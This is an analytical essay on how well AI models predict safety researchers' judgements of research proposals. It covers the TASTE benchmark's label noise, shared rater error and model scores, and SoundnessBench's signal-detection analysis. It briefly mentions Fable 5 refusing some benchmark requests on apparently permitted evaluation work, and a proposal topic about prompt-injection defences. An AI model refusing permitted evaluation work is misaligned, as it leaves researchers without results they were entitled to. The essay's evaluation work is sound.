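Agreement can be turned into an estimate of accuracy, given some assumptions. Suppose each pair of proposals has a correct answer, and each of two raters finds it with probability *p*, independently of the other. The raters agree when both are right, with probability *p*², or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − *p*)². If *A* is the agreement rate, then

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

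and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2.

An agreement rate of 77% implies that each rater is right about 87% of the time. A rate of 68% implies 80%, and the original 53% implies only 62%. TASTE's range of 70% to 82% corresponds to accuracies of 82% to 90%.

A perfect judge would match a gold label exactly when the label was right, so it would score about 87% on the final TASTE pairs. The human expert score of 77% measures one fallible researcher against another, so a model could legitimately exceed it. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites an example from another task with uncertain labels, where models scored 67% on a standard accuracy measure and humans scored 57%.

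Noisy labels also pull every judge's score towards 50%. A judge that is right with probability *q*, and whose errors are unrelated to the raters', will score *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). By this formula, the best model's 60% on TASTE would mean it was right about 64% of the time.

The formula also shows why Baig and colleagues had to filter. With labels as noisy as those from the first round, a perfect judge would score about 62%. On a test of 92 pairs, its score would, about a third of the time, fall within the range expected from guessing. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* makes the general point that when labels are uncertain enough, a test may fail to separate experts from non-experts.

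All of these numbers depend on the assumptions, and each can fail.

Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement requires assuming that they do better than chance. The equation has a second solution, in which raters are right only 13% of the time and still agree 77% of the time. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so the belief that experts do better than chance needs some other basis.

The 87% figure assumes that **every pair is equally hard**. Suppose that 54% of the pairs are obvious to everyone and raters can only guess on the rest. Raters would still agree 77% of the time (on all of the obvious pairs and half of the others), but a perfect judge would score 77%, not 87%. If raters are independent and never worse than chance on any pair, the perfect judge's score must lie between those two figures. Variation in difficulty is normal. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes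 that labelling errors often have a structure: some items are harder, some annotators are less reliable, and the same annotator does better on some occasions than on others.

The simple formula assumes that raters are equally accurate, but TASTE's gold labels come from confident raters, while the raters who check them may have any level of confidence. If the checkers were right 80% of the time, the gold labels would have to be right 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement, which is a higher accuracy than the simple formula implies.

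*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) replaces the assumption that raters' errors are independent with a weaker one, that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. Under this assumption, the accuracy of equally accurate raters is at most the square root of their agreement rate, so raters who agree 77% of the time are right at most 88% of the time. They could be right far less often, because raters who copy each other's mistakes can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong most of the time.

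### Do experts beat a coin?

Experts in machine learning agreed only modestly about research quality long before TASTE. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 researchers in natural language processing wrote 298 reviews of ideas from humans and from a language model. To measure consistency, the study split each idea's reviewers at random into two halves and used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas. The other half's scores told these two groups apart with 56.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

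On the same measure, reviewers of full papers reached 66.0% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024. Si and colleagues think ideas are harder to judge because reviewers can't see any results. That seems likely, and reviewers of proposals never have results to look at.

The NeurIPS figure comes from an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers and reached different decisions on 23% of them. The resulting 77% agreement rate isn't comparable to TASTE's, even though the numbers match. NeurIPS rejects most papers, so two committees that accepted papers randomly at the same overall rate would still have agreed on about 65% of them. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. A smaller experiment in 2014 gave similar results, and Huang estimates that committees at ICLR between 2017 and 2025 would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers.

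Discussion made little difference at NeurIPS either. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose from 0.575, when reviewers first submitted their scores, to 0.586 at the end. Authors could reply to the reviews in between, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, but it fits TASTE's finding that agreement did not rise overall.

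These results show that experts respond to some common factor, more strongly for finished papers than for ideas, but they don't show that this factor is quality. In the 2024 study, reviewers' overall scores for ideas correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and how novel (0.73) they found them, but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas written by humans and by a model, and reviews of the completed projects reversed the ranking on many measures. It is plausible that experts do better than chance at predicting which *proposals* are better, but people use expert labels with more confidence than the evidence supports.

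Critics of TASTE also complain that its raters were rushed. The raters spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, which is too little time to decide whether to commit two people to four months of work, and the misreadings suggest that haste caused some errors. More time alone may not help much, though. Si and colleagues report that their reviewers spent 32 minutes on each review and still reached only 56.1% agreement, though their proposals were much longer. Extra time would probably help most with the third of disagreements that came from misreading, confusing text or unfamiliar literature.

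### Has filtering left only the easy pairs?

TASTE discards pairs on which raters felt unsure or gave similar scores, then reports high agreement on the rest. A sceptic could say this agreement measures how easy the remaining pairs are rather than how well anyone judges research.

The sceptic is at least partly right. If the checkers had been right on only 62% of these pairs, as the formula implies for solo judgements in general, even flawless gold labels would have matched their answers only 62% of the time. The labels matched 77% of the time, so the remaining pairs must be easier than average, unless the raters share their errors. The scores are further evidence of this. The researchers who supplied the gold labels gave 25 of the benchmark's 50 proposals a 1 or a 2 and only eight a 4 or a 5, which means many of the pairs compare a weak idea with a decent one.

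A low score on TASTE is informative, because a judge that can't tell a proposal scored 4 from one scored 2 is unlikely to do better when the choice is close. A high score would be much less informative, because TASTE leaves out the close calls, which are what a laboratory needs help with once it has rejected the weak proposals.

The objection matters less for spotting vacuous proposals, because telling a plan with no content from a plan with some should be one of the easy cases. But a model had already screened the drafts, so a judge could do well on TASTE's easy pairs without seeing an empty proposal.

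### When experts share a mistake

The more serious objection is that experts can agree and still be wrong. TASTE's raters come from two institutions in a small field, and they have probably read many of the same papers and absorbed many of the same ideas about what good work looks like. If that shared background misleads them about some kind of proposal, they will agree on the wrong answer.

Dietrich and List identify this problem in the jury theorem itself in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They argue that jurors in a courtroom, and members of many expert panels, respond to a shared body of evidence rather than directly to the truth, so if the evidence misleads one of them it is likely to mislead the rest. In TASTE, that evidence is the same 280 words. Adding raters would better estimate how convincing people in the field find those words, which is not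 quite the same as how good the project would be.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no single understanding of probability can justify both the assumption that voters are competent and the assumption that they vote independently. In TASTE, for example, the raters may well be right more often than not when averaged over many pairs. But some pairs are misleading, so when one rater gets a pair wrong, there is reason to suspect that the others did too. For a single misleading pair, the raters may err independently, but they are no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

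A small amount of shared error can make the test rank a flawed judge far above a perfect one. Suppose that on one pair in five, every rater falls for the same attractive but useless idea, and that on the rest they err independently. To produce 77% agreement overall, they would need to be right about 83% of the time on the other pairs. A perfect judge would then agree with a rater on 66% of all pairs, while a judge with the raters' blind spot, but otherwise perfect, would agree on 86%.

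The claim that a good judge should match the experts needs care. Si and colleagues warn that replacing human reviewers with a model may mean "trading variance for bias", because the model is more consistent but may rely on superficial cues. Xu and colleagues show that a judge's score understates its real accuracy only if, where the label is wrong, the judge is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. A language model trained on the field's writing might well fail this condition, because it could learn researchers' errors, including any habit of mistaking familiar vocabulary for content.

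The solo verdicts of TASTE's raters agreed only 53% of the time, and the raters' most common disputes were about how AI systems will behave. This is some evidence against uniform training, but it isn't conclusive, because people can argue about details without questioning an assumption they all hold.

Another panel would be a better check. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reused 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated. The raters within each panel were consistent with one another, but the two panels' average ratings had almost no correlation. A judge model's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Both panels would have passed the usual correction for noisy raters, because it measures whether raters agree among themselves and not whether they are measuring the right thing.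 The panels also followed different procedures, and Narayanan doesn't claim to know which was right or why they diverged.

Two groups of alignment researchers would surely differ less than experts and crowdworkers did. But serious people in the field, such as Soares and his critics, disagree about which mechanisms are real, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their ten researchers may not represent the rest. A few raters who share Soares's views could score the same 50 proposals, which would take each of them a little over eight hours at TASTE's pace.

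## How well models predict safety researchers' preferences

So far, language models can barely predict TASTE's gold labels, which come from a small group of people who may share some mistakes. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models that eight companies released between October 2025 and July 2026. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite in 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 41%. Other researchers matched the labels 77% of the time.

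### The task and the scores

In the main test, each model read two proposals and the scoring guide the human raters had used, then predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher after discussion. The researcher was identified only by a code such as "R1". The instructions described the raters' backgrounds as a group but said nothing specific about that researcher. The model explained its reasons in a paragraph of 80 to 120 words, then gave a probability.

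Each model judged every pair four times, in both orders, with and without the research questions that the proposals answered. The average of the four probabilities decided its pick. Each model ran at its highest reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning it writes before answering. When Fable 5 refused a request, Baig and colleagues used its answer from the reversed order or from a lower effort setting, or an answer from Opus 4.8 if neither was available. They did this for 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt, which probably didn't change the score much.

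| Model | Released | Predicting the researcher | Giving its own view | Predicting, 52 pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% | 60% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% | 60% | 52% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 58% | 50% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 56% | 58% | 51% |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% | 62% | 40% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% | 55% | 50% |
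| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 52% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 52% | 50% | 42% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% | 62% | 56% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 49% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 48% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 48% | 41% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% | 47% | 44% |
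| GLM 5.2 | June 2026 | 46% | 47% | 36% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45% | 50% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% | 45% | 27% |

The last column leaves out every pair containing one of the four proposals that appear ten times each. On the remaining 52 pairs, other researchers matched the labels about 70% of the time.

General ability doesn't seem to predict these scores. Haiku 4.5, the oldest model on the list, did better than Opus 5, one of the newest. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

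### How much of this is luck?

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score, meaning the typical distance from 50% that luck produces, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points.

A single guesser would reach 60% only about one time in 25, but the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average, and the worst about 40%. The actual best and worst scores were 60% and 41%. The scores in between also look like guessing, since the standard deviation of all 19 is 5.1 points, almost exactly what coin flips would give.

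That match is suspiciously close, and it depends on treating both the models and the pairs as independent, which they aren't. Models learn from similar text and probably share opinions about research. If all 19 gave identical answers, they would amount to a single guess, and a score of 60% would be harder to dismiss. For the same reason, finding a result in several models may be no stronger evidence than finding it in one.

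Repeated proposals make every score less certain. A judge with a firm opinion of a proposal that appears in ten pairs may get all ten right or all ten wrong. If such opinions decided all 40 pairs containing the four most frequent proposals, the standard error would be nearly 12 points, even if the other 52 pairs were independent. The actual standard error is probably between 5 and 12 points.

Haiku 4.5 scored 56% overall but 40% on the 52 pairs without the four repeated proposals, so it must have been right on about three quarters of the pairs that contain them. The same pattern holds across the table. The average model scored 52% on the full test, with about 62% on the 40 pairs that contain the repeated proposals and 44% on the rest. The models' apparent slight edge over chance therefore comes mostly from their opinions of those four proposals.

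The typical model trails the researchers by 25 points on the full test and by 26 on the smaller set of 52 pairs, which leaves out repeated proposals, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Fable 5 trails by 17 points on the full test but by only 8, or about four pairs, on the smaller set, which could more easily be luck. TASTE shows that most models predict these researchers' preferences less accurately than their colleagues do, but it doesn't show whether the best model does too.

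The results also don't support a confident ranking of the models. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 differ by about one pair, and each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way.

Another small sign suggests that Fable 5 wasn't simply guessing. A judge that has learned what researchers have in common should do well on labels that other researchers support and badly on labels they reject. Fable 5 matched 64% of the 63 labels that most of the checks supported, and 56% of the 16 that most of them contradicted. The difference is in the expected direction, but changing one verdict among the 16 would move the second figure by six points. Kimi K3 matched 57% and 56%, so it showed no such pattern.

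### Effort, instructions and examples

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum. When Baig and colleagues had it score one proposal at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

The consistency between the two formats is encouraging, but they use the same proposals and labels, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. The gain is also only about 11 pairs, and it appears in one of the 16 models whose reasoning effort the testers could adjust. If reasoning helps with this kind of judgement, the next few models should show a gain too.

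Giving the models the scoring guide raised their average accuracy from 47% to 52%, and 15 of the 19 improved. Fable 5 gained 14 points and Opus 4.8 gained 15. Without the guide, models were asked only to choose the better proposal, so they had to guess the standards, such as which faults the researchers would overlook.

Baig and colleagues also tried showing models the researchers' past judgements. For each pair, a model received the proposals from 30 of the 45 questions, along with the reviews that researchers had given with medium or strong confidence, including scores, rankings and written comments. The model predicted verdicts on proposals from the other 15 questions. When models had both the examples and the scoring guide, average accuracy reached 55%. Kimi K3 rose to 66%, the highest of any model under any set of instructions, while Opus 5 fell to 41%.

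The written reasons make this gain look less like good judgement. One model wrote that R1 usually gave 3s, had marked down work that relied on synthetic data, and had given a 2 to a similar proposal. It then picked the other proposal. This is a sensible way to predict R1's choices, and since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, learning that person's habits could raise a score noticeably. It would be much less useful for judging a proposal on an unfamiliar topic, or one that R1 would get wrong. Baig and colleagues therefore left the examples out of the headline test.

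### Asking for the model's own opinion

Predicting another person's research taste might be harder than using one's own, particularly when that person is identified only by an anonymous code. Baig and colleagues therefore ran a second version that kept the same scoring guide but told models to use their own research taste.

Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, the largest change for any model. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 has good taste but is bad at imitating researchers, because the average over all 19 models was 52% both ways. Gains in some models were offset by losses in others. GPT-5.6 Luna went up 8 points, while Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each went down 8. Haiku 4.5, which few people would expect to have good research taste, also reached 62%.

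The two versions produce 38 scores in total. If all 38 came from independent random guessing, the highest would average about 61%. On the 52 pairs without the repeated proposals, Opus 5's gain is smaller, from 56% to 62%. The gain may well be real, since Opus 5 did better than most models on that subset with both versions, but confirming it would require testing on new pairs.

### Distracted by the question

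The clearest fault that Baig and colleagues found concerns the questions that the proposals answer, which are ones a researcher might bring to a brainstorming session. One question is about what research would help with defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) that score well on benchmarks but let new attacks through in real use. The scoring guide told raters to judge each proposal's content rather than how well it answered its question, because every proposal did that well enough.

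The prompt included this instruction, but the models often did not follow it. Of the 92 pairs, 74 compare proposals written for different questions and 18 compare proposals written for the same question. When shown the questions, Fable 5 scored 69% on the different-question pairs and 31% on the same-question pairs. Most other models also did badly on the same-question pairs, where 16 of the 19 scored below 50% and the average was 33%.

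Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 read each model's stated reasons and decide whether its choice depended mainly on how well the proposals answered the question. Fable 5 judged that it did in 42% of cases when the proposals shared a question and 5% when they did not. A model's stated reasons don't always reflect what produced its answer, so hiding the question provides more useful evidence. Hiding it raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs and made no difference, on average, on the other 74.

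Seventeen points is only three pairs out of 18. Sixteen of the 19 models improved, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because they all judged the same pairs. Still, this result is less likely to be luck than most of the others, because the testers changed only one thing and accuracy moved as they expected, only where the distraction should have been strongest.

Hiding the question removed a distraction, but the models' average accuracy on the same-question pairs rose only to 47%, about what random guessing would achieve.

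The models did worse than random, which is odd because a distraction alone should make a judge's choices random. One possible explanation is that researchers dislike proposals that follow the question too closely. In the recorded dispute over jailbreak traces, one researcher objected that the plan merely did what the question asked. If his colleagues often felt the same way, a model that favors such proposals would reliably pick the one they liked less. With only 18 pairs, the result could also be due to chance.

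Fable 5's 69% on pairs from different questions is the best evidence that any model has some real ability to predict safety researchers' preferences. A guesser would do that well on 74 pairs less than one time in a thousand, and even the best of 19 guessers would rarely do so. This evidence is weaker because some proposals were repeated and because Baig and colleagues divided the results in several ways. Fable 5's score on these pairs also fell to 61% when the questions were hidden, while Kimi K3's went from 66% to 65%.

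A laboratory would care more about the same-question result, because someone who asks a model for 80 ideas on a problem and wants the best one is comparing answers to a single question. Telling the judge to ignore how well each answer addresses the question evidently isn't enough, but leaving the question out takes no extra work.

### Unsteady verdicts

Models whose probabilities shifted more when the order of the proposals changed tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.46 across the 19 models. Fable 5 was among the steadiest. Its probabilities moved by about 4 points when the order changed and by the same amount when the testers repeated the question in the same order, so position had no visible effect. Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities moved by 25 points when the order changed and by 16 points when it stayed the same, which suggests a lot of randomness and some sensitivity to position.

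Baig and colleagues list sensitivity to order as one of the main causes of failure, but it could equally be a symptom. The averaging already cancels any constant preference for one position, and a model with no firm view of the proposals would be easily swayed by their order. The correlation is also barely significant with 19 models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception, since it moved by 20 points and still scored 56%.

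### Importance, tractability and novelty

The models may have weighed useful information about the proposals incorrectly. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models to compare each pair of proposals on one quality at a time: which one's results would matter more for safety, which project a two-person team could finish more easily (tractability), and which idea was newer. They then measured how these ratings correlated with the models' own choices and with the researchers' labels.

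| Quality, as rated by the model | Correlation with its own choices | Correlation with researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly chose whichever proposal they considered more important, but these judgments barely predicted the researchers' preferences. The two models whose importance ratings best matched the labels, Fable 5 (0.23) and Kimi K3 (0.18), also had the two best scores.

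Novelty shows the opposite pattern. The models' novelty ratings predicted the labels fairly well, but the models hardly used them when choosing. If two yes-or-no judgements each split evenly and have a correlation of *r*, they agree on (1 + *r*)/2 of the pairs. By this rough estimate, choosing by novelty alone would give between 68% and 75% accuracy. Opus 4.8, whose novelty ratings had the highest correlation with the labels, chose with 55% accuracy. It might have come close to the human score of 77% by always choosing the idea it rated as more novel.

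All five models show this result, which is one of the more surprising in the study. If the 92 pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.36 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. But some proposals are repeated, so the result is less certain than that, and a rule found by searching through one set of pairs often fails on the next. The rule of simply preferring novelty should therefore be tested on new proposals before anyone builds a judge on it.

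It isn't clear why novelty mattered so much to the researchers. The scoring guide asked them to penalise ideas that a well-known paper had already covered, which would produce some of the correlation. They may also have taken an unfamiliar idea as a sign that its author had thought about the problem. By contrast, an author can make almost any proposal sound important by connecting it to a serious danger, so a judge that relies on importance may be rewarding the way a proposal is introduced rather than its substance.

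On tractability, the models and researchers both tended to choose the project that the model rated *harder* to finish. The researchers had instructions to tolerate ideas that were slightly too big, and they may have found easy projects dull.

### What the screening removed

The proposals in TASTE had already survived several rounds of selection by models, and this affects what the scores mean.

Opus 4.6 worked backwards from 93 human-written proposals from the Anthropic fellowship to the questions that might have inspired them. It wrote 80 drafts per question, then graded these in groups of four, five times per group in shuffled order, to cut them to 20. Another grader rated how closely each remaining draft resembled one of the 93 human proposals, which Baig and colleagues had found to be a useful sign of quality. An AI agent then chose three drafts per question for quality and variety, with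 some human feedback. Finally, Opus 4.6 expanded and compressed each one ten times, and a model picked the best version.

Fewer than 4% of the drafts reached the human raters. The screening probably removed many of the differences between drafts that a model can detect, making the test harder for models. Statisticians call this restriction of range. For the same reason, height poorly predicts who scores most in a professional basketball league, where everyone is tall.

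Suppose that across all the raw drafts, a judge's scores have a correlation *r* with the researchers' scores. If both follow a normal distribution, the judge picks the researcher's favourite in a share of random pairs equal to

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%. Now suppose screening shrinks the spread of the judge's scores to a fraction *u* of what it was. The correlation becomes

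*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If *u* is one half, the correlation falls to 0.28 and accuracy to 59%, even though the judge is as good as before. These inputs are invented, but they show that a judge that scores near 60% on screened proposals could score considerably higher on the raw drafts.

Selection can also push a judge's accuracy below 50%. If some drafts survived because they sounded important and others because they were original, the important-sounding survivors will tend to be less original. A judge that looks for importance will then tend to choose proposals that researchers find unoriginal. This untested explanation would fit the results for importance and novelty, and possibly Opus 4.6's 29% on the 52 less repetitive pairs, since Opus 4.6 did the first round of grading.

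Baig and colleagues partly offset the effect by keeping only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart. It is also unclear how effective the screening was. About half of the researchers' ratings were still a 1 or a 2, and a 2 means "weak for a human". Raters who compared screened proposals with ordinary Opus 4.6 output preferred each about half the time, but they agreed with each other so rarely that the result is weak evidence either way.

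The same screening makes TASTE a poor test of whether models can detect filler, because it was designed to discard any vacuous drafts Opus 4.6 produced or rewrite them until they made a claim. When polishing, Opus 4.6 had to look for a "sharper, more falsifiable version" of each research question. The graders had to mark down generic approaches and any plan whose results wouldn't change what a sceptic did next. The writer had a list of words to avoid, including "systematic", "taxonomy" and "suite", so that the text wouldn't sound machine-made.

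TASTE therefore compares polished proposals with other polished proposals. A model could fail it and still easily reject the "robust reasoning transparency" framework. A model could also pass by learning what researchers find original, without having to notice when a plan commits its author to nothing. To test whether models can recognize empty proposals, someone would have to put them back into the dataset and ask researchers to label them as empty.

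### The researchers talked and the models didn't

A common objection is that the comparison with humans is unfair. The researchers discussed the proposals with a partner and changed their scores, whereas each model had to decide alone.

TASTE replies that the natural way to give a model more thought is to raise its reasoning effort, because a capable model should use the extra time better than it would in a scripted conversation. Raising the effort clearly helped only Fable 5. TASTE accepts that it would be more exact to conclude that models do worse than *pairs of researchers who have talked*, but leaves out this qualification because each label took two people less than an hour. It also expects that better set-ups could improve the models' scores.

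Most of TASTE's pairs came from researchers' strong-confidence judgements about proposals that addressed different questions and were scored at least two points apart. Such judgements matched the scores of the other pair of researchers 59% of the time before discussion and 79% afterwards, so a researcher working alone may have been no better at these comparisons than Fable 5.

That comparison isn't exact either, because discussion changed the scores on both sides, and solo judgements are harder to match when the people checking them also work alone. A fairer test would check how often each researcher's solo scores on TASTE's 92 pairs match the final labels of the two researchers they never spoke to. To complete the comparison, two copies of a model could argue before they answer, though copies share blind spots and so may correct fewer of each other's mistakes than two people do.

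The human score of 77% could also be too low, because it often relies on comparing one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second, and people use the five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

### Models released since the test

TASTE's published scores stop at models released in July 2026, and newer models are considerably more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports gains over Opus 5 in coding, scientific reasoning and long professional tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black-hole physics. No TASTE score is known for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

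Other tests of the newer models only partly fill the gap. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that Opus 5.5 beat human experts at choosing experiments, but on problems where the model could see the results and adjust. The evaluation group METR (2026) included a test of conceptual argument in its pre-release checks of Opus 5.5. That test is closer to judging a proposal because no experiment can supply the answer. Opus 5's score of 51% on TASTE suggests that a model that leads on other tests may not do well on this one.

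## Whether models notice that a planned experiment cannot test its claim

TASTE's labels record an overall preference, which mixes the quality of a design with its novelty and importance. Soundness is narrower and depends mainly on what the researchers will measure and what they will compare it with. A plan normally states both, so a model should have a better chance of judging soundness from the text alone. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models notice gross mismatches between a claim and its experiment but approve most plans with ordinary flaws.

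### A score that comes out high either way

Suppose a team wants to know whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the concepts that a language model learned in training. This tool splits the model's internal activity into many components, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single concept. The team plans to use a common automatic test in which a second model describes each component in words, and the score measures how well that description predicts when the component is active. The team will treat a high average score as confirmation.

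This plan isn't vacuous, because it makes a definite claim and a low score would count against it, but a high score wouldn't support it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings the scores were similar to those from trained networks.

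Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong. A result changes the odds on a hypothesis by the factor

P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false).

If a high score is 90% likely in both cases, the factor is 1 and the team learns nothing from the score. The team could easily fix this by scoring a randomly initialised copy of the same network and predicting that the trained one will do better by a stated margin. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include this comparison.

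A reader could have spotted this flaw without knowing how random networks score, by asking what the score would be if the hypothesis were false and noticing that the plan included no way to find out. Soundness is the part of substance that a reader can check from a plan in this way, though they sometimes need outside knowledge to tell whether a missing control invalidates the experiment or is a minor fault.

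### Rebuilding plans from finished papers

SoundnessBench tests this kind of reading on machine-learning research in general, with alignment as one area among many. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference and kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores, on a scale that runs up to 4. They labeled papers averaging 3 or more "sound" and those averaging 2 or less "unsound", and dropped the borderline papers in between. The sound papers average 3.22 and the unsound ones 1.77.

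Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted a research plan from each paper, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out the results. Other models broke each plan into small factual claims and checked them against the paper. About a third of the plans failed this check, which left 1,099. The check catches invented details but not omissions, so a flaw that reviewers saw in the paper could be missing from the plan.

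Some of the unsound plans are close to vacuous. One proposes changing the arithmetic inside a neural network to make its representations more "individualized". The planned experiments measure accuracy on handwritten digits and compare some images by eye, but none measures individualization, and the hypothesis barely defines the term. Reviewers gave the paper 1.0 for soundness. SoundnessBench doesn't label such cases separately, so it can't show whether they are easier for models to judge than plans with a clear claim and a bad experiment.

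The models are also asked to judge more than soundness. The standard prompt describes a weak plan as one with a "vague or trivial" hypothesis, missing controls, weak measures or fundamental flaws, and a strong plan as a "strong scientific contribution".

### Leniency and discrimination

On average, the 12 models approved most plans of both kinds under the standard prompt and rejected most of both kinds under the severe one, which told them to assume a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong. A judge could approve too many bad plans because it can't tell them from good ones, or because its threshold for approval is too low. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes these two causes.

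The theory supposes that each plan gives the judge an impression of soundness, and that the judge approves every plan whose impression exceeds some threshold. Impressions of sound plans form one bell curve and impressions of unsound plans form another, with the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called *d-prime* (*d*′). It measures discrimination, and it stays the same wherever the judge puts the threshold. If *z* is the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

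*d*′ = *z*(share of sound plans approved) − *z*(share of unsound plans approved).

For the average rates this gives

- standard prompt: *z*(0.918) − *z*(0.740) = 1.392 − 0.643 ≈ 0.75
- severe prompt: *z*(0.362) − *z*(0.199) = −0.353 + 0.845 ≈ 0.49

A judge that can't tell sound plans from unsound ones at all has a *d*′ of 0. Given one random sound plan and one random unsound plan, a judge with a *d*′ of 0.75 would pick the sound one about 70% of the time, and a judge with a *d*′ of 0.49 about 64%.

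The severe prompt therefore made the models stricter without improving their discrimination. It moved the average threshold from about one standard deviation below the neutral point to 0.6 above it. A threshold shift alone that cut the false-positive rate to 19.9% would have left recall at 46%, but recall fell to 36%. On the benchmark's project page, Ho and colleagues similarly conclude that the severe prompt "does not improve discrimination".

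However, calculating *d*′ from average approval rates can be misleading. For example, two judges could each have a *d*′ of 1.5, even though the lenient one approves 98% of sound plans and 69% of unsound ones, while the strict one approves 31% and 2%. Their average rates are about 64% and 36%, which give a *d*′ of only 0.73. Pooling judges with different thresholds underestimates how well they distinguish sound plans from unsound ones, so it is safer to calculate *d*′ separately for each model.

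| Model | Unsound plans approved, standard prompt | Sound plans approved, standard prompt | *d*′, standard prompt | *d*′, severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 98.4% | 1.06 | 0.75 |
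| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 1.04 | none |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% | 76.6% | 0.74 | none |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.4% | 92.5% | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.4% | 90.6% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | −0.07 | −0.10 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have no *d*′ for the severe prompt because they approved almost nothing. Among the other ten models, *d*′ fell clearly for seven and hardly changed for three. The average for those ten fell from 0.85 to 0.64, so the conclusion still holds, although the models discriminate a little better than the pooled figures suggest. The drop is only weak evidence that the severe prompt made them worse at discriminating, because if one bell curve is wider than the other, *d*′ changes with the threshold even when the judge's ability stays the same.

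GPT-5.4 has by far the lowest false-positive rate, but judging by the table, Opus 4.6 is probably better at telling sound plans from unsound ones and is just more lenient. Most of the table's values are uncertain by one or two tenths. A laboratory can fix leniency much more easily than poor discrimination, for instance by asking for a mark out of ten and raising the pass mark. But with a threshold that let through 80% of the sound plans, Opus 4.6 would still approve about 31% of the unsound ones.

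Larger models are also better at telling sound plans from unsound ones, though the error rates alone don't show this. Ho and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models of different sizes and correctly conclude that larger models are more permissive. The 35-billion-parameter version approved 81% of the unsound plans, against 69% for the 2-billion version. But it also approved 93% of the sound plans, against 72%, and its *d*′ was about 0.6, compared with 0.1.

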